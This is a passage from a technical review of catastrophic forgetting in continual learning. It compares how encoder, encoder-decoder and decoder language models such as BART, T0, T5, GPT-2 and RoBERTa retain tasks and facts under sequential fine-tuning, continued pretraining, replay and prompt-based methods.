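With a classifier, BART forgot almost everything except the last task. Generating the labels instead raised the average from 11.0% to 30.3%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to training on all tasks at once. The gains are much larger than the variation between the five random seeds.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because picking the closest class name can give credit to an answer that is only roughly right. Kim and colleagues required decoders to write the label exactly, which may be one reason their sequentially fine-tuned models averaged only 11%.

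Shao and colleagues also measured what training did to BART's encoder. Their measure compares how widely the feature vectors spread within each class with how far apart the classes are:

$$\mathcal{NC} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, Σ<sub>W</sub> describes the spread within classes, and Σ<sub>B</sub>† is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that describes the spread between them. A low value means that the encoder represents texts of the same class so similarly that it loses differences a later task might need. On CLINC150 the value fell from 65.8 before training to 8.7 with the classifier, but only to 53.5 with label generation. The other four datasets showed the same pattern.

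This fits the expectation that a pretrained vocabulary head disturbs the backbone less than a new classifier does. But a low value doesn't mean the encoder has lost the old classes, since tight clusters can still be easy to tell apart. When Tao and colleagues put a classifier on BART, new probes showed that BART kept about 94% of what training had added. The measure is therefore better evidence of how much the encoder changed than of how much it forgot.

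The choice of output also affected which methods helped. EWC made no real difference with the classifier (11.1% against 11.0% without it) but helped with label generation (34.7% against 30.3%). Distillation did not help with the classifier and lowered the label-generation score to 24.4%. So the ranking of methods can change even when the backbone stays the same.

Shao and colleagues then built a method, VAG, around the written labels. It applies the labels trick to words, computing the softmax only over the set *V*ₜ of tokens that appear in the current task's labels instead of BART's whole vocabulary of 50,265:

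$$P'(y_i) = \frac{\exp(w_{y_i} \cdot h)}{\sum_{v \in V_t} \exp(w_v \cdot h)}$$

Here *h* is the decoder's feature vector and *w*ᵥ is the output vector of token *v*. VAG also creates training examples for old classes by adding related words to the class name and using the result as an input. Average accuracy rose to 58.6%, and most of the improvement came from the modified softmax.

Replay still mattered more than the type of output. A classifier that replayed 1% of the old examples averaged 56.5%, nearly twice the average for label generation without replay. With 5%, the classifier reached 76.1%.

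### mT0 and BLOOMZ

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of an encoder-decoder with a decoder, and comes from the group that had probed BERT for its general knowledge of language. The study used mT0, a multilingual encoder-decoder based on T5, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual decoder. Their developers had already tuned both models on similar collections of instructions.

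The researchers trained each model on five generation tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy in a dialogue, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences are related, and writing headlines that contain a given word. They used the same learning rate for both models and no replay. After each task, they tested abilities the sequence didn't cover. They measured domain knowledge with MMLU, reasoning with six tests, including PIQA and BoolQ, and reading comprehension with RACE, a set of school exam questions.

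Their forgetting measure, FG, averages the relative drop over all tests and all stages of the sequence:

$$FG = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{R_0^e - R_m^e}{R_0^e} \times 100\%$$

*E* is a group of tests, *N* is the number of tasks, *R*₀ is the original model's score on test *e*, and *R*ₘ is the score after task *m*. The table shows FG and the scores before the first task and after the last.

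| Model | Domain knowledge | FG | Reasoning | FG | Reading | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, 1.2B | 26.8 → 22.5 | 9.18 | 45.4 → 40.2 | 7.75 | 35.1 → 29.5 | 17.45 |
| BLOOMZ, 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.54 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 6.73 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.04 |
| mT0, 3.7B | 31.0 → 20.1 | 20.15 | 48.6 → 38.4 | 16.73 | 41.1 → 30.5 | 28.42 |
| BLOOMZ, 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.63 | 56.2 → 47.0 | 11.09 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.56 |

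The smaller models forgot similar amounts. Of the larger two, mT0 forgot more domain knowledge and reasoning, and slightly more reading comprehension. Luo and colleagues infer that decoder-only models may retain more, and that the advantage may grow with model size. They suggest the cause is either left-to-right generation or the training objective.

The domain-knowledge scores can't support this inference. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Both larger models started only five or six points above that level and finished below it, at 20.1% and 24.3%, so both had lost whatever the test could detect. Luo and colleagues point out that the models ended close to guessing when they discuss model size, but they don't apply the point to architecture.

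The reasoning tests are better evidence for the mT0 models. Random guessing would average about 37% across the six tests. The larger mT0 started twelve points above that level and lost roughly ten of them, while BLOOMZ started about nineteen points above it and lost nine.

The reading comprehension results show the opposite pattern at the end of the sequence, where BLOOMZ had lost 16.9 points and mT0 had lost 10.7, although their FG values are nearly equal. FG averages over all five stages, so a model that drops early and then recovers a little can score as badly as one that keeps falling.

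The larger mT0 also learned less than BLOOMZ. Its simplification score rose from 39.0 to 39.9, while BLOOMZ's rose from 38.0 to 46.7, and it gained less on the other four tasks as well. A model that learns less usually forgets less, so this makes mT0's losses look worse. The smaller gains may also mean that the shared training settings didn't suit mT0. A test of social bias also suggests that something more general may have gone wrong. The larger mT0's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 57.2% to 50.6%, where 50% means no preference, so it finished near chance on this test as well as on domain knowledge and reasoning.

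Decoders in the same study differed more from each other than mT0 did from BLOOMZ. LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters and was not instruction-tuned, had FG values of 34.6 for domain knowledge, 31.3 for reasoning and 31.7 for reading, all higher than those of the larger mT0. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the same LLaMA, had values of 18.1, 7.6 and 10.3.

Instruction tuning didn't always reduce forgetting. BLOOMZ forgot more than BLOOM, the model it came from, though it had started with higher scores and so had more to lose. mT0 forgot more than BLOOMZ in reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the encoder was the reason, because the models were pretrained differently and the comparison used one task order and only two pairs of similarly sized models.

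### Why T0 seemed to forget so little

A year earlier, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) had reported almost the opposite about encoder-decoders in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They started from T0, which its developers had tuned on 50 datasets, and taught it eight generation tasks in sequence. Luo and colleagues later took all five of their own tasks from these eight. The other three were writing haiku, answering questions about COVID-19 from memory, and writing tweets in the style of a given celebrity.

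At the end, the 3-billion-parameter T0 had 98.0% of its reference performance and the 11-billion-parameter version 99.8%. For example, the smaller model put the required word in the right place in 32% of headlines before training, 81.0% just after learning the task and 77.5% at the end. On twelve datasets that T0 had never trained on, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 48.2% to 46.6% in the smaller model and from 65.6% to 64.4% in the larger one. Reversing the order of the tasks gave similar results with the smaller model.

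Scialom and colleagues describe the reference as the best performance of a model fine-tuned on one task. But the reference scores they report exactly match the model's scores just after it learned each task in the sequence. The percentages therefore measure retention, much like backward transfer, and can't show whether earlier tasks made later ones harder to learn.

The result is mild mainly because of replay. In separate tests on simplification, headlines and haiku, T0 without replay catastrophically forgot the tasks in the twelve unseen datasets. With 0.25% replay, it kept almost all of its performance on them and learned the new task just as well as it did without replay.

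Scialom and colleagues' main experiments used a much larger share of replay than de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' experiments on BERT. Replayed examples made up about 1% of training in the BERT experiments, whereas the 1% in Scialom and colleagues' experiments was the fraction of each earlier dataset they kept for replay. They counted 100,000 examples per dataset, so T0's original 50 datasets alone added about 50,000 replayed examples to each new task's 100,000. By the eighth task, replayed examples made up more than a third of the training data.

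This replay probably also protected the twelve datasets it didn't include. They cover tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and continual training on 50 other datasets would keep T0 answering in the form the tests require.

*Forget About It*, a later study of T0, supports this explanation. It trained one T0 on a similar sequence of tasks without replay, and another on all the tasks except simplification. After 2,000 training steps on other tasks, the first model's loss on simplification was of the same order of magnitude as that of the model never trained on it. LAMOL, a method in which the model generates its own examples of old tasks, didn't protect T0 either. In the experiments by Scialom and colleagues, the smaller T0 scored 33.6% on the twelve unseen datasets after training with LAMOL.

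Scialom and colleagues also asked what makes T0 so stable under replay. An ordinary T5 of the same size, without T0's instruction tuning, retained the eight tasks about as well, and even the smallest T5 kept most of what it learned. A 3-billion-parameter model with random weights did badly, and they conclude that the ability to learn continually comes from pretraining. The random model is weak evidence for this because it hardly learned the tasks at all. Its haiku score was 9.6 both just after training on haiku and at the end, compared with about 60 for T0. The T5 results are more informative, and they suggest that a model with replay needs neither instruction tuning nor great size to retain its tasks.

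### Facts in T5 and GPT-2

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, studied facts instead of tasks. They continued pretraining on news articles from May 2020 to April 2021 and tested whether models kept facts that don't change, such as where someone was born, and whether they learned new ones. The encoder-decoder model was a T5 with 737 million parameters, and the decoder-only model was a GPT-2 with 774 million.

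In the main experiment, T5's accuracy on unchanging facts fell from 24.2% to 12.9%, while GPT-2's fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. The difference may be partly due to the training setup, since GPT-2 trained on only a tenth of the articles and T5's learning rate was ten times higher. Jang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which both models trained on the smaller set of articles at each of two learning rates.

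| Model and learning rate | Old facts: before | Old facts: after | Share lost | New facts: before | New facts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 0.0001 | 24.2 | 17.5 | 28% | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 6% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| T5, 0.001 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 54% | 8.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-2, 0.001 | 38.1 | 23.0 | 40% | 4.4 | 1.6 |

At the lower learning rate, T5 still lost a much larger share of its old facts, but it also learned more. Jang and colleagues measure this trade-off by dividing the points lost on old facts by the points gained on new ones. The ratio was 1.06 for T5 and 1.58 for GPT-2, so GPT-2 forgot more for each new fact it learned. At the higher rate, GPT-2 lost more points than T5 and also got worse at new facts, so a rate that suits one model can evidently harm the other.

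The tests also differed. T5 filled gaps in sentences, as it had in pretraining, and needed no preparation. GPT-2 can't easily fill a gap at the start of a sentence, so the researchers asked it questions about the new facts instead. They also fine-tuned it briefly on 5,000 similar examples before each test so it would answer in the right form.

That preparation could have hidden some of GPT-2's forgetting. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the updated T5 from the main experiment on a large set of facts of the same general kind, it scored 44.1%, close to the 44.6% that the original T5 scored after the same fine-tuning. On a test whose kinds of fact didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, the updated T5 scored only 2.0%, compared with 4.4% for the original. So fine-tuning can restore or reteach much of what a model seems to have lost, as new probes do for BERT. GPT-2's preparation was far shorter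 than this fine-tuning, but T5 had none before the gap-filling tests.

Replay also affected the two models differently. The replay method, Mix-Review, mixed Wikipedia text into the news, starting with a large share and reducing it over time. It did little for T5, which kept slightly more old facts than with plain training but learned fewer new ones. GPT-2 retained more with Mix-Review than with any other method, scoring 38.9% on old facts, slightly higher than before training on the news.

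A difference in learning rate doesn't fully explain this. With both models at a learning rate of 0.001 on the smaller set of articles, Mix-Review improved GPT-2's score on old facts by nine points and T5's by between two and three. Jang and colleagues suggest that seeing old text during training helped GPT-2 recover its knowledge during the brief fine-tuning before the test. Methods that froze existing weights and added new ones worked well on both models.

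### Which half forgets?

An encoder-decoder could behave like an encoder in one half and like a decoder in the other. Scialom and colleagues, citing earlier work, say in their appendix that decoders are known to forget more than encoders. One might also expect this of the two halves of T5 because of the way cross-attention divides their roles. If T5's decoder does forget more than its encoder, freezing the encoder should do little to prevent forgetting.

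The T5 runs by Jang and colleagues suggest otherwise. Three of their methods froze the encoder, added trainable parts to it and left the decoder unfrozen. The table shows accuracy on unchanging facts and on facts that had changed since T5's pretraining, such as who heads the European Central Bank.

| Method on T5 | Unchanging facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 1.6 |
| Plain continued pretraining | 12.9 | 10.2 |
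| Frozen encoder with LoRA | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Frozen encoder with two adapter layers | 19.6 | 12.3 |
| Frozen encoder with a second, small encoder | 20.3 | 12.7 |

Freezing the encoder and adding new parts prevented between a third and two-thirds of the forgetting, and the models learned more of the changed facts. So updating the original encoder contributes to forgetting, which is consistent with the large changes that Shao and colleagues measured in BART's encoder under a classifier.

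The new parts may have helped by absorbing changes that would otherwise have reached the decoder. Jang and colleagues also found that T5 struck a better balance when they froze only the encoder than when they froze the decoder too. Without a run that freezes only the decoder, the two halves can't be compared directly.

### Newer models

More recent work on instruction tasks finds little difference between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) tested three variants of LoRA on T5-XL, an encoder-decoder with about 3 billion parameters, and on three Llama decoders. The tasks came from SuperNI, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. The table shows forgetting, in points, for one task order.

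| Method | T5-XL | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 10.12 | 10.09 | 9.19 | 10.52 |
| GainLoRA | 3.13 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| Latent-LoRA | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The choice of method mattered far more than the choice of model, and the methods ranked in the same order on all four models. Final accuracy was also similar across models. With O-LoRA, for example, T5-XL averaged 37.9% and Llama-2-7B 40.1%. These methods are designed to limit forgetting, so accuracy may not be as close under plain fine-tuning of the whole model.

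Differences in model size also complicate other comparisons across studies. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* reports forgetting scores below 2.3 for Llama and Mistral models on one sequence of tasks, and contrasts them with earlier results on small language models. Those earlier studies, including the one that introduced the Progressive Prompts method, used T5, so the newer models are both larger and have a different architecture.

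Continual-learning studies use a narrow range of encoder-decoders. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) names T5, which dates from 2019, as the usual encoder-decoder backbone. Newer encoder-decoders exist. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes how Google researchers turned Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, into encoder-decoders by reusing its weights and training further. After instruction tuning, the version whose encoder and decoder each have 2 billion parameters did about 7% better than the original 2-billion-parameter model. Google's *T5Gemma 2* applies the same approach to the newer Gemma 3. It also merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one step, which makes the decoder more like a decoder-only model.

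No continual-learning study of these models appears to exist, although they would suit one better than mT0 and BLOOMZ do. Researchers could fine-tune Gemma 2 and its encoder-decoder version, which began with the same weights, on the same sequence of tasks. The Hugging Face model page also offers two versions of each encoder-decoder. One was pretrained to continue a text after the encoder processes its beginning, and the other was pretrained with UL2, a mixture of objectives that includes filling in missing spans. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

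Such a test would still have to account for the encoder-decoder version having about twice as many parameters as the decoder it came from. The encoder-decoder version may also have lost some of Gemma 2's knowledge during conversion, as in *BidirLM*, so researchers would need to test both models' general knowledge before the first task.

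## Do findings about continued pretraining carry over?

Findings about continued pretraining carry over better than most continual-learning findings, at least where researchers have measured both model types the same way. A small BERT and a small GPT trained on the same text forgot in similar patterns, and the same remedies helped both. BERT-style models' reputation for forgetting almost nothing during continued pretraining comes largely from tests that fine-tune the model before measuring what it has lost.

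Continued pretraining is a separate test of whether findings transfer because each model keeps its original objective and output head. This removes one large difference between the model types, but their attention patterns and objectives still differ.

### BERT and RoBERTa on physics abstracts

The best-known encoder result comes from Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa further on five batches of physics abstracts, each with 20,000 abstracts from two subfields, without using any method to reduce forgetting. To measure forgetting, they fine-tuned these models on two tasks unrelated to physics and compared them with the original models fine-tuned in the same way. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

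The table gives accuracy in percent before the first batch and after the fifth. In the "frozen" rows, only a linear classifier was trainable. The last two rows come from SentEval, a set of tests that train small classifiers on a model's sentence vectors.

| Test | RoBERTa: before | RoBERTa: after | BERT: before | BERT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, full fine-tuning | 93.40 | 92.90 | 93.05 | 92.45 |
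| QNLI, full fine-tuning | 92.73 | 92.07 | 90.43 | 90.01 |
| Tweets, frozen | 60.05 | 58.05 | 59.85 | 56.70 |
| QNLI, frozen | 69.43 | 67.55 | 77.87 | 73.44 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.46 | 85.67 | 84.51 | 80.62 |
| Detecting swapped words | 90.84 | 85.89 | 88.96 | 85.96 |

With full fine-tuning, both models lost less than a point. Cossu and colleagues conclude that neither model shows clear signs of forgetting, but the other rows show losses of about two to five points. Fine-tuning evidently recovers much of the loss. BERT did get better at a SentEval test of sentence structure.

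Sequential fine-tuning on the same kind of abstracts had a very different result. When RoBERTa learned to classify them two subfields at a time, it ended at 19.95%, having forgotten all but the last of the five tasks. But the tests differed as well as the training, because the classifier had to handle every task at once, while the further-pretrained models were trained afresh on each one.

The further-pretrained models also learned little from the abstracts, which may partly explain why they forgot so little. Pretraining on all of them at once raised BERT's accuracy at classifying abstracts from 82.57% to 83.49%, and RoBERTa's by only 0.01 points.

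Cossu and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to self-supervised training, in which the answers come from the text or image itself. In their image experiments, a model that kept filling in masked parts of images lost about four points on a control task, while two that kept learning from labelled images lost 13 and 20. This is fair evidence that the objective matters, but none of their models predicted the next token, so the results don't show that a decoder would forget as little.

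In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with more text. They trained RoBERTa on research papers in biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order, then fine-tuned the final model on two tasks from each field. On the two biomedical tasks, it scored 82.09 and 79.60, compared with 82.03 and 78.07 for the original RoBERTa. On one computer science task, its score was more than eight points higher than the original's.

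These tasks come from the same fields as the training text, so they can't measure whether RoBERTa lost older, more general knowledge, the loss Cossu and colleagues set out to test for. Comparing the final model with the original can also miss a gain that the model made on biomedical papers and then partly lost. In both studies, though, plain continued pretraining left the encoder about as useful for later fine-tuning as before.

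### Two kinds of perplexity

Studies of decoders usually measure perplexity directly, without fine-tuning. For a text of *T* tokens, a decoder's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A masked model has no such quantity because it doesn't predict text from left to right. Researchers can instead hide a set *M* of tokens and compute

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log P(x_t \mid \text{all tokens outside } M)\right)$$

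BERT's perplexity is usually lower than a decoder's because its task is easier. To predict "France" in "The capital of France is Paris", a decoder can use only "The capital of", while BERT can also use "is Paris". BERT's perplexity also depends on how many tokens the researchers hide. So a perplexity of 8 for BERT and 46 for GPT doesn't mean that BERT is the better model, and a ten-point rise doesn't mean the same thing for both.

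Researchers can still compare whether perplexity on old text rises or falls in each model, which order of domains does the most harm, and what share of the rise a remedy prevents. They can also compare percentage changes from each model's starting perplexity, but only roughly, because a 10% rise may not reflect the same loss of knowledge in both models.

### A small BERT and a small GPT on the same text

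Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide the closest comparison in *ELLE*. They pretrained a BERT and a GPT, each starting with about 30 million parameters, on five kinds of text in turn: Wikipedia and books, news, Amazon reviews, biomedical papers, and computer science papers. Each kind of text supplied about 3.4 billion tokens.

The table shows the average rise in perplexity on the earlier domains by the end of the sequence. The weight penalty is MAS, a method related to EWC. Replay drew one training example in ten from stored text, and distillation trained the model to match its earlier predictions. ELLE combines replay, a model that grows at each stage, and a learned marker for each domain.

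| Method | BERT: rise | GPT: rise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain continued pretraining | 9.81 | 80.48 |
| Weight penalty (MAS) | 9.75 | 80.28 |
| Replay | 3.16 | 19.83 |
| Distillation | 1.92 | 11.19 |
| ELLE | 0.44 | 4.31 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models. Replay prevented 68% of BERT's rise and 75% of GPT's, while the weight penalty prevented less than 1% of either. EWC, which Qin and colleagues tried only on BERT, did not help.

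Domain order also affected both models in the same way. Under plain training, perplexity on earlier text had risen most after training on the Amazon reviews, by 21 points in BERT and 177 in GPT. It then fell partway back as the models trained on the two sets of academic papers.

GPT's rises look about eight times larger than BERT's, but its perplexity started much higher. The second stage allows a fairer comparison, because Wikipedia and books are then the only earlier domain. Training on news raised perplexity on Wikipedia and books by 70% in BERT (5.54 from 7.96) and by 82% in GPT (37.96 from 46.54). With replay, the rises were 20% and 27%. GPT therefore forgot somewhat more relative to its starting perplexity. The direction fits Touchent and de la Clergerie's explanation, since GPT computes a loss on every token, but the gap is modest and comes from one pair of small models.

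BERT did forget here, unlike the encoders that Cossu and colleagues fine-tuned. Qin's BERT was smaller and trained on far more new text, but how forgetting is measured also matters. Perplexity shows forgetting before fine-tuning can repair it.

### GPT-2 and RoBERTa on 159 domains

Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, used a much longer sequence. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on up to 159 domains, drawn from Wikipedia and academic papers, with one pass through each and no replay. They ordered the domains either by similarity, so that the models saw nearly all the Wikipedia text before most of the papers, or at random.

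GPT-2 small started with an average perplexity of 27.90 on these domains. It ended at 22.47 when the domains were in random order and at 27.52 when similar domains were adjacent. In the second case, perplexity on the Wikipedia domains rose from 26.71 to 46.05, but improvement on the papers offset this in the average. When Yıldız and colleagues trained on the papers first, the model got worse on the papers and better on Wikipedia.

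Random order probably helps because the model keeps returning to both kinds of text. When similar domains were kept together, GPT-2 did better on domains it had seen recently, up to about 40 steps back, so this order suits a specialist in the latest field more than a single model for everything. The smallest GPT-2 both learned and forgot the most.

A 2025 revision of the paper adds Llama-2-7B, which got worse with continued pretraining. Its perplexity rarely improved on domains smaller than 75 megabytes, and its scores on question-answering tasks fell to chance. Yıldız and colleagues think most of the domains were too small to improve a model already trained on two trillion tokens.

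RoBERTa, by contrast, showed no evident forgetting, and training on even one broad subject area improved its scores on others. Yıldız and colleagues note that this agrees with Cossu's findings, and they suspect that architecture explains the contrast. Both versions of their paper call RoBERTa an encoder-decoder, but it is encoder-only, so these results provide no evidence about encoder-decoder models like T5.

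They are also weak evidence about encoders. Yıldız and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity isn't well defined for masked models, yet they computed RoBERTa's with the formula for GPT-2. The values were close to 1, which would mean the model was almost certain of every token. This is probably because RoBERTa could see the tokens it was supposed to predict, since its attention doesn't hide them. If so, the test mostly measured copying, and a model can lose a good deal of knowledge without getting worse at copying. RoBERTa's original training data also included Wikipedia, so part of the sequence wasn't new to it.

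Jin and colleagues tested RoBERTa properly, by having it predict hidden words. Its perplexity on biomedical papers was about 29% lower after training on all four fields than before training on the first. This confirms that an encoder can improve over a sequence, as GPT-2 did when the training order was random. But Jin's sequence contained only academic papers and had no shift as large as the one from Wikipedia to science.

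### Updating large decoders

Developers of large decoders now use continued pretraining routinely, and much of the current practice follows Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. Their recipe combines replay with a change to the learning rate. Pretraining usually lowers this rate along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

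Here *t* is the current step and *T* is the total number of steps. By the end of training, the learning rate has fallen to the small value η<sub>min</sub>, at which the model would adapt slowly to new text. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raise the rate back towards η<sub>max</sub>, which they call re-warming, and then lower it again over the new data.

Re-warming makes larger updates, which also disturb what the model already knows. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found that re-warming a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at first made it worse on both old and new text. Over a run of 297 billion tokens, it recovered on the new text and overtook a model trained from scratch.

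Replay offsets the damage to old knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues first trained decoders on the Pile, a large English collection, and then on hundreds of billions of tokens of either newer English text or German. Old text made up 5% of the second stage for English and 25% for German. It replaced some of the new text, so replay didn't increase training compute. The updated 405-million-parameter models matched models retrained from scratch on all the data, both in final loss and in average benchmark score. A 10-billion-parameter model did the same in the English test, the only one they ran at that size.

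The initial setback from re-warming may also help explain Llama's poor results on small domains, where training could end before the model recovers, though Yıldız and colleagues didn't test this. Large models' benchmark scores can dip early even when learning is going well. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) describes this "stability gap" in models trained on medical text. Their scores on medical tasks fell before rising, while their perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles improved throughout. In a short experiment, a temporary drop can therefore look like lasting forgetting.

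Later work has mostly refined the recipe. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that predicts a model's loss during training from the learning-rate schedule and the difference between old and new data, which helps developers choose settings before an expensive run. Some developers use far more than 5% replay. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one team that used 60%, and DeepSeek, which used 30% when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on another six trillion tokens to improve its programming. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, still describes replay as widely used and often effective. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), by Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, studies replay alongside a method that reduces conflict between updates for old and new data.

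### Does replay play the same part in encoders?

Replay helped in Qin's experiment but added almost nothing for Jin's RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, Jin's models trained with and without replay differed by less than a point on the biomedical tasks, and the one with replay was slightly worse at predicting hidden words in biomedical papers. Distillation worked best overall in Jin's study and also beat replay in both of Qin's models.

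The difference between old and new text probably explains more of this than the model type does. Jin's four fields share an academic style, whereas Qin's training moved from encyclopedia articles to product reviews. Ibrahim likewise used five times as much replay for decoders when the new text was German as when it was more English. Without replay, a decoder can forget a lot when the text changes sharply. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a pretrained GPT-2 Medium on prose, Python, maths, biomedicine, Chinese and JavaScript in turn, and perplexity on earlier domains rose by an average of 54%. That figure comes from ordinary training, used as a baseline for a new method whose workings the paper doesn't disclose.

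Replay still matters more in practice for decoders, because people often use them straight after pretraining or light instruction tuning. Users normally fine-tune an encoder for their own task, which repairs much of the damage from continued pretraining. Running Cossu's test on the matched Ettin models would show how much of the difference remains when both types get the same fine-tuning.

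## Do the remedies developed on encoders work on generative models?

Most of the remedies work on generative models when the answers are short labels. Replay helps all three model types, a separate prompt for each task works on both BERT and T5, and a statistical classifier on frozen features roughly matches joint training on every type. There is much less evidence for tasks with longer answers, and some of the most accurate methods can't generate text of that length.

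### Replay with examples the model writes itself

Stored replay needs little adaptation, because old prompts and answers replace old texts and labels. A generative model can also write examples of its old tasks, so developers don't have to keep the original data, which may be private.

Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, built the best-known method of this kind on the smallest GPT-2. It works as follows:

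1. Write every task as a context, a question and an answer. For a film review, the question asks whether the review is negative or positive.
2. Train the model on each example in two ways at once. It learns to give the answer after the context and question, and it learns to write the whole example after a special marker. The second loss counts a quarter as much as the first.
3. Before each new task, give the model the marker and let it write examples of the old tasks. In the main version, these number 20% of the new task's training examples.
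4. Discard the few malformed examples, mix the rest with the new data, and train on the mixture as in step 2.

If all tasks share one marker, early tasks can almost disappear from the training mixture. At a ratio of 1% instead of 20%, the first task supplies about 1% of the data for the second task but only about 0.01% for the third, because the model generates examples from a mixture in which the first task was already rare. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried giving each task its own marker and an equal share of the generated examples.

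In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on five varied tasks in sequence, including answering questions and translating questions into database queries. LAMOL, which replays examples of earlier tasks that the model generates itself, averaged 74.3% when each task had its own marker. Sequential fine-tuning averaged 51.5% and joint training 76.6%. Real examples were more efficient in this task order, since replaying 5% of them gave 74.5%. In the reverse order, the generated examples scored a point higher than the real ones.

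Some generated examples didn't match their marker. For instance, the model sometimes produced a film review when given the marker for database queries. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) attributes the remaining gap between LAMOL and joint training to these mismatches.

Sun and colleagues also tested LAMOL on the five classification datasets that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had used with BERT. LAMOL averaged 76.5%. MbPA++, which stores BERT's training examples and briefly adapts the model before each prediction, scored about 71% in the original study and 74.2% when Sun and colleagues reimplemented it. The comparison favours GPT-2, which trained on each dataset nine times, while BERT in the original study trained once. LAMOL scored three points below the average of GPT-2 models trained separately on each dataset, and the original MbPA++ scored three points below BERT trained on all five datasets together.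 The two kinds of replay therefore did about equally well relative to what each model could learn.

LAMOL did much worse in later tests with many similar classes. *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (Momeni, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) reports that it scored 58.4% on CLINC150 and 42.6% to 48.6% on three other datasets, where joint training reached 89% to 95%. The paper labels the model BART, but *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner* (Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues, 2024) gives the same scores and identifies the model as GPT-2.

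The number of classes may explain the drop. Each of the ten CLINC150 tasks had about 1,000 training examples, so a 20% ratio gives about 200 generated examples. By the last task, these have to cover 135 old classes, or about one and a half per class. The original experiments were also easier than class-incremental learning because the question could reveal the task. LAMOL later failed to protect T0's abilities in experiments by Scialom and colleagues, which is further evidence that its early success doesn't generalise well.

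Newer methods try to improve the generated examples. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the original model writes new examples by imitating a few in its prompt, the latest version of the model rewrites the answers, and the method then selects a varied set of good examples. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models*, this needs less data than ordinary replay. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* describes another successor, HMI-LAMOL, which uses BERT to compress the training data into "memory traces" that guide the generator. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) warns that generated examples can still decline in quality and contain invented material.

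### A new prompt for each task

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, provide some of the most direct evidence of transfer, because they tested one method on BERT and T5 with the same 15 classification tasks. The method freezes the model and trains a soft prompt for each task, which is a short series of vectors placed before the input. For task *k*, the model receives

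$$[P_k, P_{k-1}, \dots, P_1, x]$$

where *x* is the text and only the newest prompt, *P*ₖ, is trainable. Old prompts never change, so nothing is forgotten, but a new task can still draw on them. The model must know the task at test time to use the right prompts. BERT also needs a new classifier for each task, while T5 writes the label with its existing vocabulary head.

The table gives average scores in percent after all 15 tasks, with 1,000 training examples per class.

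| Method | BERT-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 41.7 | 7.4 |
| One prompt, retrained on every task | 59.5 | 10.9 |
| Stored replay | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Separate prompts, used alone | 67.2 | 77.0 |
| Progressive Prompts | 69.3 | 79.5 |
| Joint training | 69.9 | 76.3 |

Progressive Prompts nearly matched joint training on BERT and beat it on T5. It also outperformed separate prompts on both models, which shows that earlier tasks helped with later ones. With 20 examples per class, it led separate prompts by 2.9 points on BERT and 6.4 on T5.

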